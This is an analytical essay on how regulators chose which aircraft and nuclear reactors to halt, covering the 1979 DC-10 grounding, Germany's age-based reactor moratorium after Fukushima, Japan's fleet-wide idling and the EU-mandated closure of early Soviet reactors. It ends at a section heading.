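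The FAA could limit the halt to some DC-10s only as long as the use of a forklift explained the cracks, and at first it did not seem to explain those of 5 June. The agency had also begun to recheck the paperwork behind the DC-10's original approval, and early results suggested that the pylon might not meet the certification rules, according to the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979). That put every DC-10 in doubt, so the FAA grounded the whole type.

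The Air Line Pilots Association demanded a re-examination of the whole aircraft "from nose to tail", Time reported, but the FAA chose three subjects: the certification of the pylon, the airlines' maintenance, and the slats, which provide lift at low speed. At Chicago, the engine that broke off had cut hydraulic lines, which caused the slats on the left wing to retract and that wing to stall.

On 13 July the FAA restored the certificate after finding that the DC-10 met the rules in the areas it had investigated. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), published in December, attributed the loss of the engine to maintenance damage but also criticised the design for being so easy to damage.

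With hindsight, grounding only the aircraft serviced with forklifts would have been close to the right decision. But it would have been hard to defend on 6 June, because the FAA had just learned that aircraft that had passed inspection were flying with cracks, and it had reason to doubt its own approval of the design.

### Can one country's halt bind others?

The FAA needed a separate regulation to bar foreign DC-10s, because suspending the type certificate stopped only US-registered aircraft. Foreign DC-10s that were already in the United States or on their way could leave, but only empty and by the most direct feasible route.

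The European authorities set their own terms for a return to service. On 18 June, representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines met in Zurich, with three FAA observers, and approved a programme of inspection and maintenance. Each country would decide for itself whether to let its aircraft fly on that basis. On 19 June, the FAA confirmed to the British authority that the pylon assembly was its only concern, although its inquiry into the slats was still open. Britain cleared its aircraft that day. A week later, the Europeans formally asked the United States to admit the aircraft they had cleared, and the United States refused.

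The US government told the appeals court in *British Caledonian v. Bond* that a separate judgement of this kind was "considerably risky". This view has some merit, because the regulator in the country of design works most closely with the manufacturer and approved the design. But the British authority had used fatigue tests that the FAA had not required, so it was not relying on less evidence. The court held that the treaties leave such questions to the country where the aircraft is registered.

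Judge Robb ruled that the ban broke the Chicago Convention and rejected the FAA's claim that American law gave it the power to impose the ban. The Federal Aviation Act's section on airworthiness certificates covered only US-registered aircraft, and the Act required the FAA to respect treaties when using its general powers.

After the ruling, the United States could still stop foreign aircraft at once. Its standard air transport agreements let it suspend an airline's permission without consultation if the home country's failure to keep to the safety standards required urgent action. To use that power, the government would have had to accuse the other country of that failure. The court recognised that this was diplomatically awkward but said the government had to make the accusation if it wanted to rely on it.

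The court ruled in 1981, well over a year after the ban had ended. It agreed to hear the case partly because bans this short would otherwise always end before a judge could review them. The ban had applied to the airlines for its full five weeks, and the court expressed no opinion on whether they could recover damages. The law limits what one country can impose on another's aircraft, but courts may not enforce those limits until after a ban has ended.

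Regulators in different countries have mostly agreed on more recent halts. The FAA sent US owners of A320s a matching order on the same day as EASA's, and gives the European order as its reason (FAA, 2026). In February 2021 Britain barred 777s with the suspect Pratt & Whitney engines from its airspace, although no British airline flew them. That ban resembled the one the American court had condemned, but the airlines that flew these aircraft had already parked them and had little reason to object. The 1979 conflict arose only after the Europeans had cleared their DC-10s, when two competent regulators disagreed about whether the same aircraft was safe.

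## How did Germany and other countries choose which reactors to stop after Fukushima?

The German government chose by age when it stopped reactors in March 2011. Unlike the aviation regulators that halted a single variant, it had no suspect part to guide the choice. The accident had happened in Japan, its course was still unclear, and it had not revealed a new fault in any German plant.

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, the German government announced a three-month moratorium while experts reviewed the safety of all 17 German reactors. The next day Chancellor Angela Merkel said that the seven reactors that had started operating before the end of 1980 would shut down for that period, as Nicola (2011) reported in *Germany to shut down seven reactors*. An eighth, Krümmel, was newer but had been off the grid since July 2009 after a series of incidents.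 The other nine could keep running.

Germany shut down its nuclear industry in stages. A law of August 2011 permanently closed the eight idle reactors and set final dates between 2015 and 2022 for the other nine. The last three ran until 15 April 2023 because parliament extended their operation during the energy crisis that followed Russia's attack on Ukraine, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste.

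Germany had also decided to leave nuclear power before the accident. In 2002 it banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing plant could produce, which gave plants an average working life of 32 years. In December 2010 a new government raised those limits by about 12 years' worth of production per plant. The moratorium suspended that extension three months later.

### Why 1980?

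The cut-off fell in a gap between two generations of reactors. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's country profile *Germany 2011* (2011), Philippsburg 1, the youngest of the seven, first supplied the grid in May 1979 and entered commercial operation in March 1980. The next reactor, Grafenrheinfeld, did not reach the grid until December 1981. Any cut-off between March 1980 and December 1981 would have selected the same seven plants.

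The seven reactors were also close to the end of the operating life foreseen in the 2002 law. By August 2011 they had been in commercial operation for 31 to 36 years. Their unused allowances from 2002 added up to less than one year of their combined output, so closing them took little from their owners beyond the recent extension. Krümmel had been in commercial operation for only 27 years, and its unused allowance would have lasted more than seven years even at full power.

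Critics thought the moratorium was electorally motivated. Several regional elections were due within weeks, and polls had shown even before the accident that more than half of Germans opposed a nuclear revival. Nicola quoted the opposition leader Sigmar Gabriel, who called the moratorium a "transparent trick", and an energy analyst who considered it a tactical decision with no strategy behind it.

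But age had advantages as a first criterion. The government could apply it within a day without inspecting any reactors, and newer reactors generally have to meet stricter design requirements. A crude criterion is easier to justify for a three-month pause than for permanent closure, provided somebody uses the pause to check it.

### Did age track the danger seen at Fukushima?

The earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid, and emergency generators took over. About an hour later, the tsunami flooded the site. Each reactor's two emergency generators failed because they were in the basement of its turbine building, and the pumps that supplied cooling water failed too. Three reactor cores melted. A criterion aimed at this danger would have selected plants that could flood, lose all power or lose their cooling water.

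Germany's Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), a panel of independent experts that advises the environment ministry, had two months to examine all of these. It rated how far each plant could withstand events worse than those it was designed for, using levels 1 to 3 above a basic level. At Level 3, a serious failure was practically impossible. *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), a submission by the US campaign group Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, includes a translation of the RSK's summary. The table combines the RSK's ratings with the IAEA's reactor data. A question mark means that the plant could reach at least that level if its operator supplied more proof.

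| Reactor | Type | First on the grid | Flood | Loss of all normal and emergency power | Loss of cooling water supply | Aircraft crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | Pressurized water | 1974 | 3 | 1? | 1 | 1? |
| Biblis B | Pressurized water | 1976 | 3 | 1? | 1 | 1? |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | Pressurized water | 1976 | 1? | 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Brunsbüttel | Boiling water | 1976 | 1? | 2 | 3 | 1? |
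| Isar 1 | Boiling water | 1977 | 1 | 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Unterweser | Pressurized water | 1978 | Below 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Philippsburg 1 | Boiling water | 1979 | 1? | 2 | 3 | 1? |
| Krümmel | Boiling water | 1983 | 2 | 1? | 1 | 2 |
| The nine that kept running | Seven pressurized water, two boiling water | 1981–1989 | 1? to 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

A reactor's age was a poor guide to how well it was protected against flooding. Only three German reactors reached the top level of flood protection, and the moratorium stopped two of them, Biblis A and B. The seven reactors it stopped also included Unterweser, the only plant that could not reach Level 1 on the documents it had supplied. A flood criterion would have singled out Unterweser and left Biblis running.

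Two of the seven oldest plants, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1, were the only ones at Level 3 for cooling water, because they had separate backup systems for supplying it. This was almost the reverse of the assumption behind the moratorium.

Age matched the ratings for loss of power more closely. All nine reactors that kept running reached Level 2, while five of the eight that closed still had to prove that they met Level 1. But the other three, Brunsbüttel, Unterweser and Philippsburg 1, also reached Level 2. If the government had chosen reactors by this rating alone, it would have kept those three available and stopped Krümmel, which was already off.

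Only the rating for aircraft crashes divided the reactors exactly as the age limit did. None of the seven oldest reactors had shown more than the lowest degree of protection, which corresponds to the impact of a Starfighter, a light military jet. Krümmel and the nine others had shown that they could withstand the impact of a heavier Phantom. The older plants' weakness was real and mattered for terrorism as well as accidents, but aircraft played no part in the Fukushima accident.

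The three oldest boiling water reactors, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1 and Philippsburg 1, had another weakness, which the table leaves out. Boiling water reactors rely on a large pool of water that condenses steam and helps to cool the core. If a pipe connected to the pool leaked at one of these three, operators had to start cooling the reactor down by hand in time, and the RSK could not establish what would save the plant if they failed. The design of the two newer boiling water reactors at Gundremmingen was clearly better in this respect, because the building itself kept enough water in the pool.

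These ratings are rough because the RSK had to set its levels without detailed analysis, relied on answers from the operators and assumed that every plant matched its licence. It also warned against offsetting a plant's strengths in one area against weaknesses in another, so adding up the ratings would not identify the most dangerous reactor. The ratings are still the best plant-by-plant comparison the government had when it made the closures permanent. They support the age limit for some hazards and contradict it for others.

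### What the two commissions advised

The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) reported in mid-May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against flooding and power failure. Scientists considered a tsunami as large as the one at Fukushima practically impossible in Germany. Every German plant had at least one more connection to outside power than the Japanese reactors and more emergency generators, at least two of them protected against external impacts. Robustness did not vary consistently with design or age, which was the crucial finding for the government's choice of plants. Older plants had started with weaker designs, but their owners had added emergency systems that sometimes made them very robust, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*.

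The RSK recommended neither closing nor restarting the seven oldest plants, as Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report* notes. It set no pass mark and stated that its levels were not regulatory requirements. Even so, OSW's *Report from an expert commission on the safety of reactors* (2011), an analysis from a Polish research centre, said that none of the 17 reactors had passed and that the three oldest had done worst. The Blue Ridge group told advisers to the US nuclear regulator that Germany's exit had a sound technical basis, attached the RSK report as evidence, and urged them to consider a phase-out in the United States too. The report gives little support to that argument, since it describes German plants as better protected than the ones that failed at Fukushima.

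Merkel had also appointed an Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, whose members included academics and bishops. In its report, *Germany’s energy transition*, published on 30 May 2011, the commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. It argued that less risky sources could replace nuclear power and that Fukushima had shaken public confidence in expert judgements of safety. It did not claim that German reactors had become more dangerous. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the commission's view was that people's perception of the risks had changed, even if the risks themselves had not.

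The Ethics Commission wanted the eight idle reactors to stay off permanently because their absence had shown that Germany could replace their 8.5 gigawatts of capacity. The same argument would have applied equally well to any other eight reactors of the same total capacity, if those had been switched off in March. So a temporary selection by age became permanent partly because Germany had managed without the selected reactors. This reasoning was least favorable to Krümmel, which was newer than Grafenrheinfeld, a reactor that ran until 2015, and was in the first group largely because it was already out of service.

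For the other nine, the Ethics Commission proposed an order based on each plant's remaining risk and its importance to the regional grid. An annual review would decide when and which plants could close. Parliament instead fixed the dates in advance:

- Grafenrheinfeld by the end of 2015
- Gundremmingen B by the end of 2017
- Philippsburg 2 by the end of 2019
- Grohnde, Gundremmingen C and Brokdorf by the end of 2021
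- Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 by the end of 2022

The law followed the Ethics Commission's advice on the eight reactors and roughly on the deadline, but safety ratings had little influence on the order of closure. According to the Constitutional Court's later account, the official reasons for staggering the closures were to speed up the exit, give owners about 32 years of operation and protect the electricity supply. Gundremmingen B and C, two boiling water reactors on the same site, were connected to the grid eight months apart but had closing dates four years apart. Philippsburg 2 started after Grohnde but had to close two years earlier.

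### Could the government stop a reactor without finding a danger?

In Germany the states, rather than the federal government, supervise reactors directly. On 16 March 2011 the federal environment ministry therefore wrote to the states, asking them to act uniformly under Section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, a power to intervene against dangers from a nuclear plant (Wieland 2014). Two days later the state of Hesse ordered RWE, one of the country's four big electricity companies, to stop its Biblis reactors.

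Critics immediately questioned this use of the power. Norbert Röttgen, the environment minister, said the power allowed the states to act as a precaution. Öko-Institut (2011), a German environmental research institute, replied that it was not enough to say that a suspicion of danger could justify a halt, and concluded that the orders were probably unlawful. Its objection is hard to dismiss because the orders relied on the plants' age and an accident abroad, and the safety review that might have found a danger had only just begun.

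Hesse also skipped the formal hearing that German law normally requires before such an order. It argued that RWE already knew the main points and had commented on them in the media. RWE obeyed the order, although a lawsuit would normally have suspended it because Hesse had not made it immediately enforceable. RWE later became the only one of the companies to sue.

In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled for RWE because the state had not heard the company properly and the ministry had exceeded its discretion, according to Power Magazine. On 20 December 2013 (the date given in Gärditz's *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*), the Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeal because the state had not justified the missing hearing. The dismissal made the ruling binding and allowed claims for damages. But Biblis never restarted, because the law of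 August 2011 had already ended its right to produce electricity. The judgment on the DC-10 ban of 1979 also came too late to change the halt.

Parliament had much more freedom than the state ministries. RWE, its rival E.ON and the Swedish state company Vattenfall challenged the August law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of it. The court accepted that Fukushima had probably revealed no new danger in German plants, but held that parliament could still respond to the accident. It reasoned that nuclear accidents are extremely unlikely but potentially enormous, and that how much of that risk to accept is largely a political question. However, the court said a change in public opinion alone would often not justify a sudden reversal that devalued investments the law had protected.

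The court let parliament cancel the 2010 extension without compensation, since the companies had done nothing to earn it and had held it for only a few months. The companies' strongest claims concerned the 2002 allowances, which were compensation for the first phase-out. Because of the fixed dates, RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all of their allowances in their own plants, while E.ON and a fourth company, EnBW, had capacity to spare. The court found no adequate reason for this difference.

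Krümmel accounted for most of Vattenfall's loss. It held about two thirds of the unused allowances in the first group, and it was the only German reactor that the law closed well short of 32 years of operation. The government's side argued that Vattenfall was to blame, because faults at Krümmel had kept it idle. The court disagreed, because until August 2011 the company had no deadline for using up its allowance. The court concluded that parliament could have grouped the reactors differently, or compensated Vattenfall, without slowing the phase-out.

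The judgment required parliament to remedy the unequal treatment by June 2018 and to deal with investments that owners had made in reliance on the 2010 extension, but it did not reopen any reactor. Parliament passed an amendment in July 2018 that never took effect, and the court announced in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that parliament had still not fulfilled its duty. The government and the companies settled the compensation in 2021, ten years after the moratorium.

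### What other countries stopped

Most other governments let existing reactors keep running and instead required equipment upgrades or changed their plans for new plants. The main exception was Japan, where every reactor eventually went idle.

| Place | Response | What set its scope | Did it stop running reactors at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Moratorium, then a staged exit | Start-up date, then planned lifetimes | Yes, the oldest |
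| European Union | Stress tests of all nuclear plants | Every plant, whatever its age or design | No |
| Switzerland | End to plans for replacement reactors | Political decision about future plants | No |
| China | Freeze on approvals | Whether a project already had approval | No |
| United States | Orders in 2012 for better vents | Containment design | No |

The EU began its stress tests in 2011 after national leaders called for a review of every nuclear plant in the Union. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. The tests covered the loss of power and cooling, the management of severe accidents, and external events such as floods. National regulators then reviewed each other's results and drew up action plans. The German report found a high degree of robustness, but Germany submitted it on 31 December 2011, almost five months after the law had closed the eight reactors.

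The tests could show where a plant needed better equipment, but they were badly suited to deciding which plants should close. A critique published by Greens/EFA (2011), a group in the European Parliament, pointed out that the specifications contained no criteria for judging a plant's safety and left out the effects of ageing. Because the tests did not cover problems such as worn pipes and fatigued metal, their results cannot show that old reactors are as safe as new ones, which limits their use in judging Germany's choice.

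Switzerland made a political decision much like Germany's but applied it to the future. In May 2011 its government gave up plans to replace the country's five reactors and hoped to close them by 2034 (Bellona 2011). In *Lessons Fukushima 11032011*, the Swiss nuclear regulator rated its plants' precautions against severe accidents very highly by international standards, but agreed to look for improvements. If that assessment was right, the existing plants did not need to stop immediately, and the government could still decide against building more. China's freeze was more limited in duration and purpose. The authorities held back new projects while they reconsidered safety, and they let operating reactors keep running.

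Of these responses, the American orders of 2012 most closely matched a weakness seen at Fukushima. When a core overheats, steam and hydrogen build up pressure inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. To release it, operators need a vent that works even when the plant has lost power. The RSK had listed venting among the protections against hydrogen explosions that had evidently failed or been missing in Japan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better vents on all reactors with containments of the Fukushima type, whatever their age, and did not shut any of them down while the work was done.

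Unlike the moratorium, a German halt based on reactor type would have covered all six boiling water reactors, including Gundremmingen B and C, and left Biblis, Neckarwestheim 1 and Unterweser running. That would not have been clearly better, because Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1 had the best protection against losing their cooling water, and Gundremmingen had solved the pool problem that the older boiling water reactors shared. Selecting by manufacturer would not have narrowed the choice, since Kraftwerk Union had built all 17 reactors.

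## How did all of Japan's reactors come to stop?

Japan's reactors stopped as each came due for a routine inspection, required about every 13 months, and almost none then got permission to restart. Nobody ordered them to shut down as a group, whereas the German government used start-up dates to choose which reactors to shut down.

By June 2011, 35 of Japan's 54 reactors were idle for various reasons. Facts and Details' *Japan Shuts Down All of Its Nuclear Plants and Slowly Restarts Them* cites a Yomiuri Shimbun report that the other 19 would all be off by the summer of 2012 if nothing restarted. The last of them, Tomari 3, stopped for inspection on 5 May 2012. The inspection was due to take about 71 days, but World Nuclear News could give no date for the reactor's return.

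A reactor's place in the inspection cycle had little to do with how safe it was. Three ministers stated in *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* (Edano, Kaieda and Hosono, 2011) that both running and idle reactors met the existing law. A reactor that had finished its inspection just before the earthquake could run for another year, while an identical one still under inspection stayed off.

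Because the government issued no general order, it never had to show that a particular reactor was dangerous. The utilities had no order to challenge in court, whereas RWE was given one in Germany and challenged it. Because the halt had no formal start, no one had specified what would end it.

### The request to Hamaoka

The government did single out one plant, Hamaoka, on the Pacific coast of central Japan. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked its operator, Chubu Electric Power, to stop all the reactors there until it had built defences such as a sea wall. He cited an official estimate that the region had an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 within 30 years. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, the chance of such an earthquake in the two to three years needed to build the wall was roughly 13% to 18%. An earthquake would not necessarily have caused an accident,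 but few of the risks regulators deal with are close to this high.

Kan had no legal power to stop the plant. When a reporter asked about the legal basis, he said he had "simply made a request" and would try to persuade Chubu if it refused, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office.

Chubu agreed three days later but maintained that the plant was already safe. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* (2011) reported that the company's simulations put the highest likely tsunami at 6 metres, and that the site stood 6 to 8 metres above sea level behind sand dunes of 10 to 15 metres. In *Measures to a request for suspension of operation at Hamaoka* (2011), Chubu Electric Power explained that it could run a nuclear plant only with the public's trust. It had also asked the economy minister to confirm several points meant to protect its customers and shareholders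 from excessive losses.

Chubu probably had little choice. A senior Chubu official called the request "close to an order" in Asahi Shimbun's *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. Chubu expected compliance to cost an extra 700 million yen a day in replacement power, and it left the company with only 3% more capacity than the expected summer peak.

Nuclear experts disagreed about the request. One professor told the Asahi that Hamaoka could keep running once it had more emergency power and a better plan for severe accidents. Another thought the government should have consulted the Nuclear Safety Commission, its expert advisory body, first. A third, who had long wanted the plant closed, doubted that a wall would be enough. One cabinet minister worried that other plants would stop "in a domino effect".

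Units 4 and 5 stopped on 13 and 14 May, and unit 3 was already off for inspection. The Hamaoka shutdown was the only part of the Japanese halt that began with a stated condition for ending it. Chubu completed a 1.6-kilometre sea wall in December 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *New safety measures for Hamaoka*, but by then a new regulator was writing new rules for every plant. None of the Hamaoka reactors has run since the shutdown.

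### Stress tests and local consent

The government's first attempt to restart idle reactors failed at Genkai, in the south-west. On 18 June 2011 the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, declared the idle plants safe, and the mayor of Genkai approved the restart of two reactors. On 6 July Kaieda suddenly called for stress tests, and the next day the mayor withdrew his approval (The Japan Times, 2011). "What was all that talk about Genkai's safety?" the mayor asked, according to Kyodo News' *Japan to conduct nuclear plant 'stress tests' amid safety concerns* (2011).

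The tests had two stages. In the first, the operator of an idle reactor calculated how far its important equipment could withstand events worse than it was designed for. The nuclear safety agency then reviewed the result, and the Nuclear Safety Commission checked that review. Passing this stage was supposed to allow a restart. The second stage was a fuller assessment of every plant, which would decide whether running reactors could keep operating.

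Existing law did not require either stage of the tests. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, said on 21 July that the economy minister still had the legal power to approve restarts and that local approval was "not a legal requirement". The tests were meant to offer "a stronger sense of safety", according to *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2011). The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check the results, but a reporter pointed out the same day that its head did not regard the tests as a precondition for restarting. The commission and the ministers therefore disagreed about the purpose of the results.

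Local consent was just as informal but often harder to get. Power companies sign safety agreements with the prefecture and town that host a plant, and these usually require consent before a restart. The agreements are not legally binding (The Japan Times, 2018), but local governments had already used them to delay reactors before the accident (Sugawara, Inamura and colleagues, 2009, *Analysis of Relationship between the Local Governments and the Power Companies*).

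After Fukushima, towns within about 30 kilometres of a plant had to draw up evacuation plans, and many argued that they should also have a vote on restarts. *Disagreeing with 'local agreement'* (Nakazawa and Tatsumi, 2021) describes how seven more municipalities negotiated with Chubu over the Hamaoka plant. Requiring consent from all seven would have made a restart almost impossible, and the agreement they signed in 2016 did not mention consent. The towns had a fair claim, since an accident would affect them too, but each additional veto made it less likely that engineering alone would decide when a reactor could run.

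### From an informal halt to a legal one

The government made one exception before it had new rules. On 8 June 2012 Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda called for the restart of Ohi 3 and 4, two reactors in western Japan that had passed their stress tests and been waiting for local consent. Nuclear Engineering International reported that forecasts for a hot summer showed a 15% power shortage in the region, which the two reactors could cut to less than 1%.

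The Japanese Communist Party's *JCP Shii protests against restart of Oi nuclear reactors* (2012) objected that the government did not yet know the cause of the accident and had not finished its own interim safety measures. Greenpeace argued that experts, not politicians, should judge safety. The two reactors restarted in July and ran until September 2013, when they went offline and joined the other reactors awaiting review.

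The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened on 19 September 2012. It was independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, to which the old safety agency had belonged. The NRA decided to finish its new requirements before letting any more reactors restart.

The requirements took effect on 8 July 2013, almost 28 months after the accident. They closed two gaps that had affected every plant in the country. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *New Regulatory Requirements for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), operators had decided for themselves how to prepare for severe accidents, and regulators had no legal way to apply new standards to existing reactors. Plants now needed protection against the largest plausible tsunami, power supplies in places that would not flood, and a second control room from which staff could keep the reactor cool. They also had to prepare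 for terrorism, volcanic eruptions, tornadoes and forest fires.

From then on, each plant's halt had a legal basis and a condition for ending it, but the reviews took much longer than expected. Before the rules took effect, utilities were expected to apply for reviews of up to 12 reactors within a month, and NRA officials thought a review might take at least half a year, according to The Japan Times' *NRA makes new reactor safety regimen official* (2013). The first reactor to pass, at Sendai in the south-west, restarted in August 2015, 25 months after the rules took effect.

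Other reactors waited much longer. Kansai Electric applied for Mihama 3 in March 2015 and had permission to run it beyond 40 years by November 2016, but the reactor did not return to service until July 2021, according to JAIF (2025), the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Tsuruga 2, whose site has a disputed fracture zone, spent nine years in screening, and its owner then had to consider reapplying.

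Judges could also stop a reactor after the regulator, the governor and the town had approved it. An injunction kept reactors at Takahama offline until the Osaka High Court overturned it in March 2017 (*Nuclear Power Plant Reactivation in Japan*, 2019).

### The fleet in 2026

| Date | Reactors running | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 19 | 35 of 54 already idle |
| May 2012 | 0 | Tomari 3 went into inspection |
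| July 2012 | 2 | Ohi 3 and 4 restarted |
| September 2013 | 0 | Ohi 3 and 4 went offline again |
| August 2015 | 1 | First restart under the new rules |
| August 2026 | 11 | 15 had restarted under the new rules |

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and has 33 now, so 21 have closed permanently. Some official counts give 24 closures, but they include reactors retired before the accident, such as Hamaoka 1 and 2. The figure of 11 running reactors comes from The Straits Times' *Japan's top Chubu execs to resign*. Routine inspections probably explain at least part of the gap between 11 and 15.

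The latest restart was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which belongs to TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. In August 2025 it was one of four reactors that had NRA approval but still lacked local support. The governor of Niigata gave his consent late that year, and TEPCO restarted the reactor on 21 January 2026, nearly 14 years after it stopped. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) reports that the plant now has a sea wall 15 metres above sea level, several backup power sources and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions. The governor's consent also covered unit 7, which has not restarted.

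Hamaoka is further from restarting than it was ten years ago. In January 2026 Chubu disclosed problems with the earthquake data it had given the NRA. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), an independent committee reported in September that staff were suspected of understating how strongly an earthquake could shake the plant because senior managers had pressed them over delays to the restart. The president and chairman resigned. On 25 September Chubu withdrew its applications to restart units 3 and 4, the first time misconduct had ended a review, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. The company still intends to reapply.

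### Did every reactor have to be idle?

The main argument for stopping the whole fleet is that the same agency had approved every reactor under earthquake guidelines that barely mentioned tsunamis. The reactors differed in design, age and exposure to tsunamis, but if the approvals were unreliable, the safety of every reactor was in doubt, as was the safety of every DC-10 in June 1979.

Refusing restarts also gave the government power over the utilities when it had very little under the law. Until parliament changed the law in 2012, nobody could require an old plant to meet a new standard. An idle reactor earns nothing, so its owner had a strong reason to build whatever the new rules required.

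Critics of the halt can point out that Europe and the United States improved their plants without one. Japan's safety agency had also confirmed emergency measures at every plant by July 2011, when many reactors were still running. Operators could have done some of the later work during regular inspections, which take a couple of months each. The NRA did not require all the work to be finished before a restart. Mihama 3 returned to service a year before its backup facility for terrorist attacks was ready.

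Some of the idle time also added little safety. Parliament could create an independent regulator and change the law without the reactors being idle. Once the NRA had approved a plant and the owner had finished the work, waiting for a governor's consent did not improve the equipment, although it gave local governments time to examine the plant and improve their evacuation plans.

The halt was easiest to justify before July 2013, while there were no adequate rules to judge a reactor by. After that, Japan might have achieved most of the same improvements by keeping only the most exposed plants off and letting the others run while their owners met fixed deadlines. But someone would have had to decide which plants were most exposed, and in 2011 the agency responsible for that judgment had lost the public's confidence and had just declared all of the idle plants safe.

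The Hamaoka scandal shows how difficult sorting the reactors would have been even later. Chubu had begun manipulating its data by about 2012, and the NRA had that data for years before an outside whistleblower prompted it to question the company in 2025. Managers' impatience with the long review seems to have encouraged the cheating, which counts against the halt. But if the NRA had relied on Chubu's figures to let Hamaoka run during the review, the reactors would have been operating in one of Japan's most dangerous earthquake zones because of false data.

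## When have reactors been closed by design type?

Japan's reactors went idle regardless of design, but in eastern Europe the European Union singled out two early Soviet types. It required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close eight reactors of these types as a condition of membership. Reactors of later Soviet designs kept running, some on the same sites.

### What the early Soviet designs lacked

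Western regulators expect a plant to survive a complete break of the largest pipe in its cooling circuit. To do so, it needs emergency pumps big enough to replace the lost water and a containment strong enough to hold the escaping steam. No nuclear plant had suffered such a break when the heads of nine western European regulators assessed the Soviet designs in *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000), a report by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA).

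The RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, has a core of 2,000 tonnes of graphite with water running through 1,661 separate fuel channels. In the original design, the chain reaction sped up when the water turned to steam, and the shutdown system worked poorly. After Chernobyl, operators changed the fuel, put extra neutron absorbers in the core and added fast-acting shutdown rods. But the RBMK still had no complete containment. The newer units have leak-tight compartments around part of the cooling circuit, but not around the upper pipes and steam drums. The oldest units have no such compartments. According to the Government of Canada, the missing structures could not be added because of the plants' size and layout.

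The VVER is a pressurized water reactor, like most Western reactors. The designers of the first standard version, the VVER-440/230, assumed that the main pipes would never break. They built its safety systems to handle a leak from a hole no more than 32 millimetres across, so the emergency pumps were small, and the rooms around the reactor leaked and could withstand little pressure. Backup systems also stood too close together, so a single fire or flood could disable all of them.

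The one great strength of the VVER-440/230 is that it holds more than twice as much water per megawatt as any Western plant, so it heats up slowly when something fails. Fires at Greifswald in East Germany in 1975 and in Armenia in 1982 knocked out all key safety functions for several hours, but neither led to any release of radioactivity.

The next version, the VVER-440/213, can cope with a complete break of a main pipe, and its containment condenses the steam in water. The larger VVER-1000 also has safety systems equivalent to Western ones. WENRA still thought it seemed less safe overall than the VVER-440/213, because it had lost nearly all the smaller reactor's advantages.

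### From the Munich summit to the accession terms

After Chernobyl, Western governments wanted the riskiest Soviet reactors closed, but took years to decide which designs were beyond repair. Germany acted first, closing the four VVER-440/230s at Greifswald in 1990. It found that the newer VVERs under construction in eastern Germany could meet Western standards at an acceptable cost, but abandoned them because no investor would take on the licensing risk, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*, an industry account.

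At the G7 summit in Munich in July 1992, Chancellor Helmut Kohl pushed for a programme to shut the RBMKs and refurbish the more modern types, as The Independent reported. The German company Siemens similarly proposed spending at least 4 billion marks on upgrading VVERs, including the first-generation VVER-440/230, and nothing on RBMKs, according to the campaign group WISE International. Siemens could expect to win some of that work, but its proposal shows that some in the West still considered the VVER-440/230 worth upgrading.

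The summit agreed on quick safety improvements for the existing plants, and on studies of how to replace the less safe ones and upgrade the newer ones. Kohl had asked for $700 million, but the G7 pledged $100 million. The Los Angeles Times (1992) judged this enough for only the shortest-term relief, since a lasting upgrade would cost billions.

A 1993 European Commission study classed both the RBMK and the VVER-440/230 as insufficiently safe and impossible to upgrade, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants in Bulgaria, Lithuania* (2011). The Commission kept this classification in Agenda 2000, its 1997 plan for enlargement. By then the objection was partly economic. The EU required closure because upgrading the reactors to Western standards seemed uneconomical, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear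 decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). Engineers can establish that a reactor has no containment, but whether a substitute is worth building depends on who pays and how many years the reactor has left.

Before accession talks began, Western governments had offered aid in exchange for closing reactors. Bulgaria promised to close Kozloduy 1–4 by 1998 in return for help with safety reviews. Slovakia promised to close the two oldest reactors at Bohunice, known as V1, by 2000 in return for German export credits for a newer plant. Neither country met its deadline. The World Nuclear Association blames slow and inefficient Western help.

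The prospect of EU membership was a much stronger incentive. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Slovakia had wanted to run Bohunice V1 until 2012, but began planning for closure by 2008 after the EU indicated that 2012 was unacceptable. Bulgaria's deputy foreign minister said his country would settle the Kozloduy closures without delaying the start of its accession talks.

### Did upgrades make some of the reactors safe enough?

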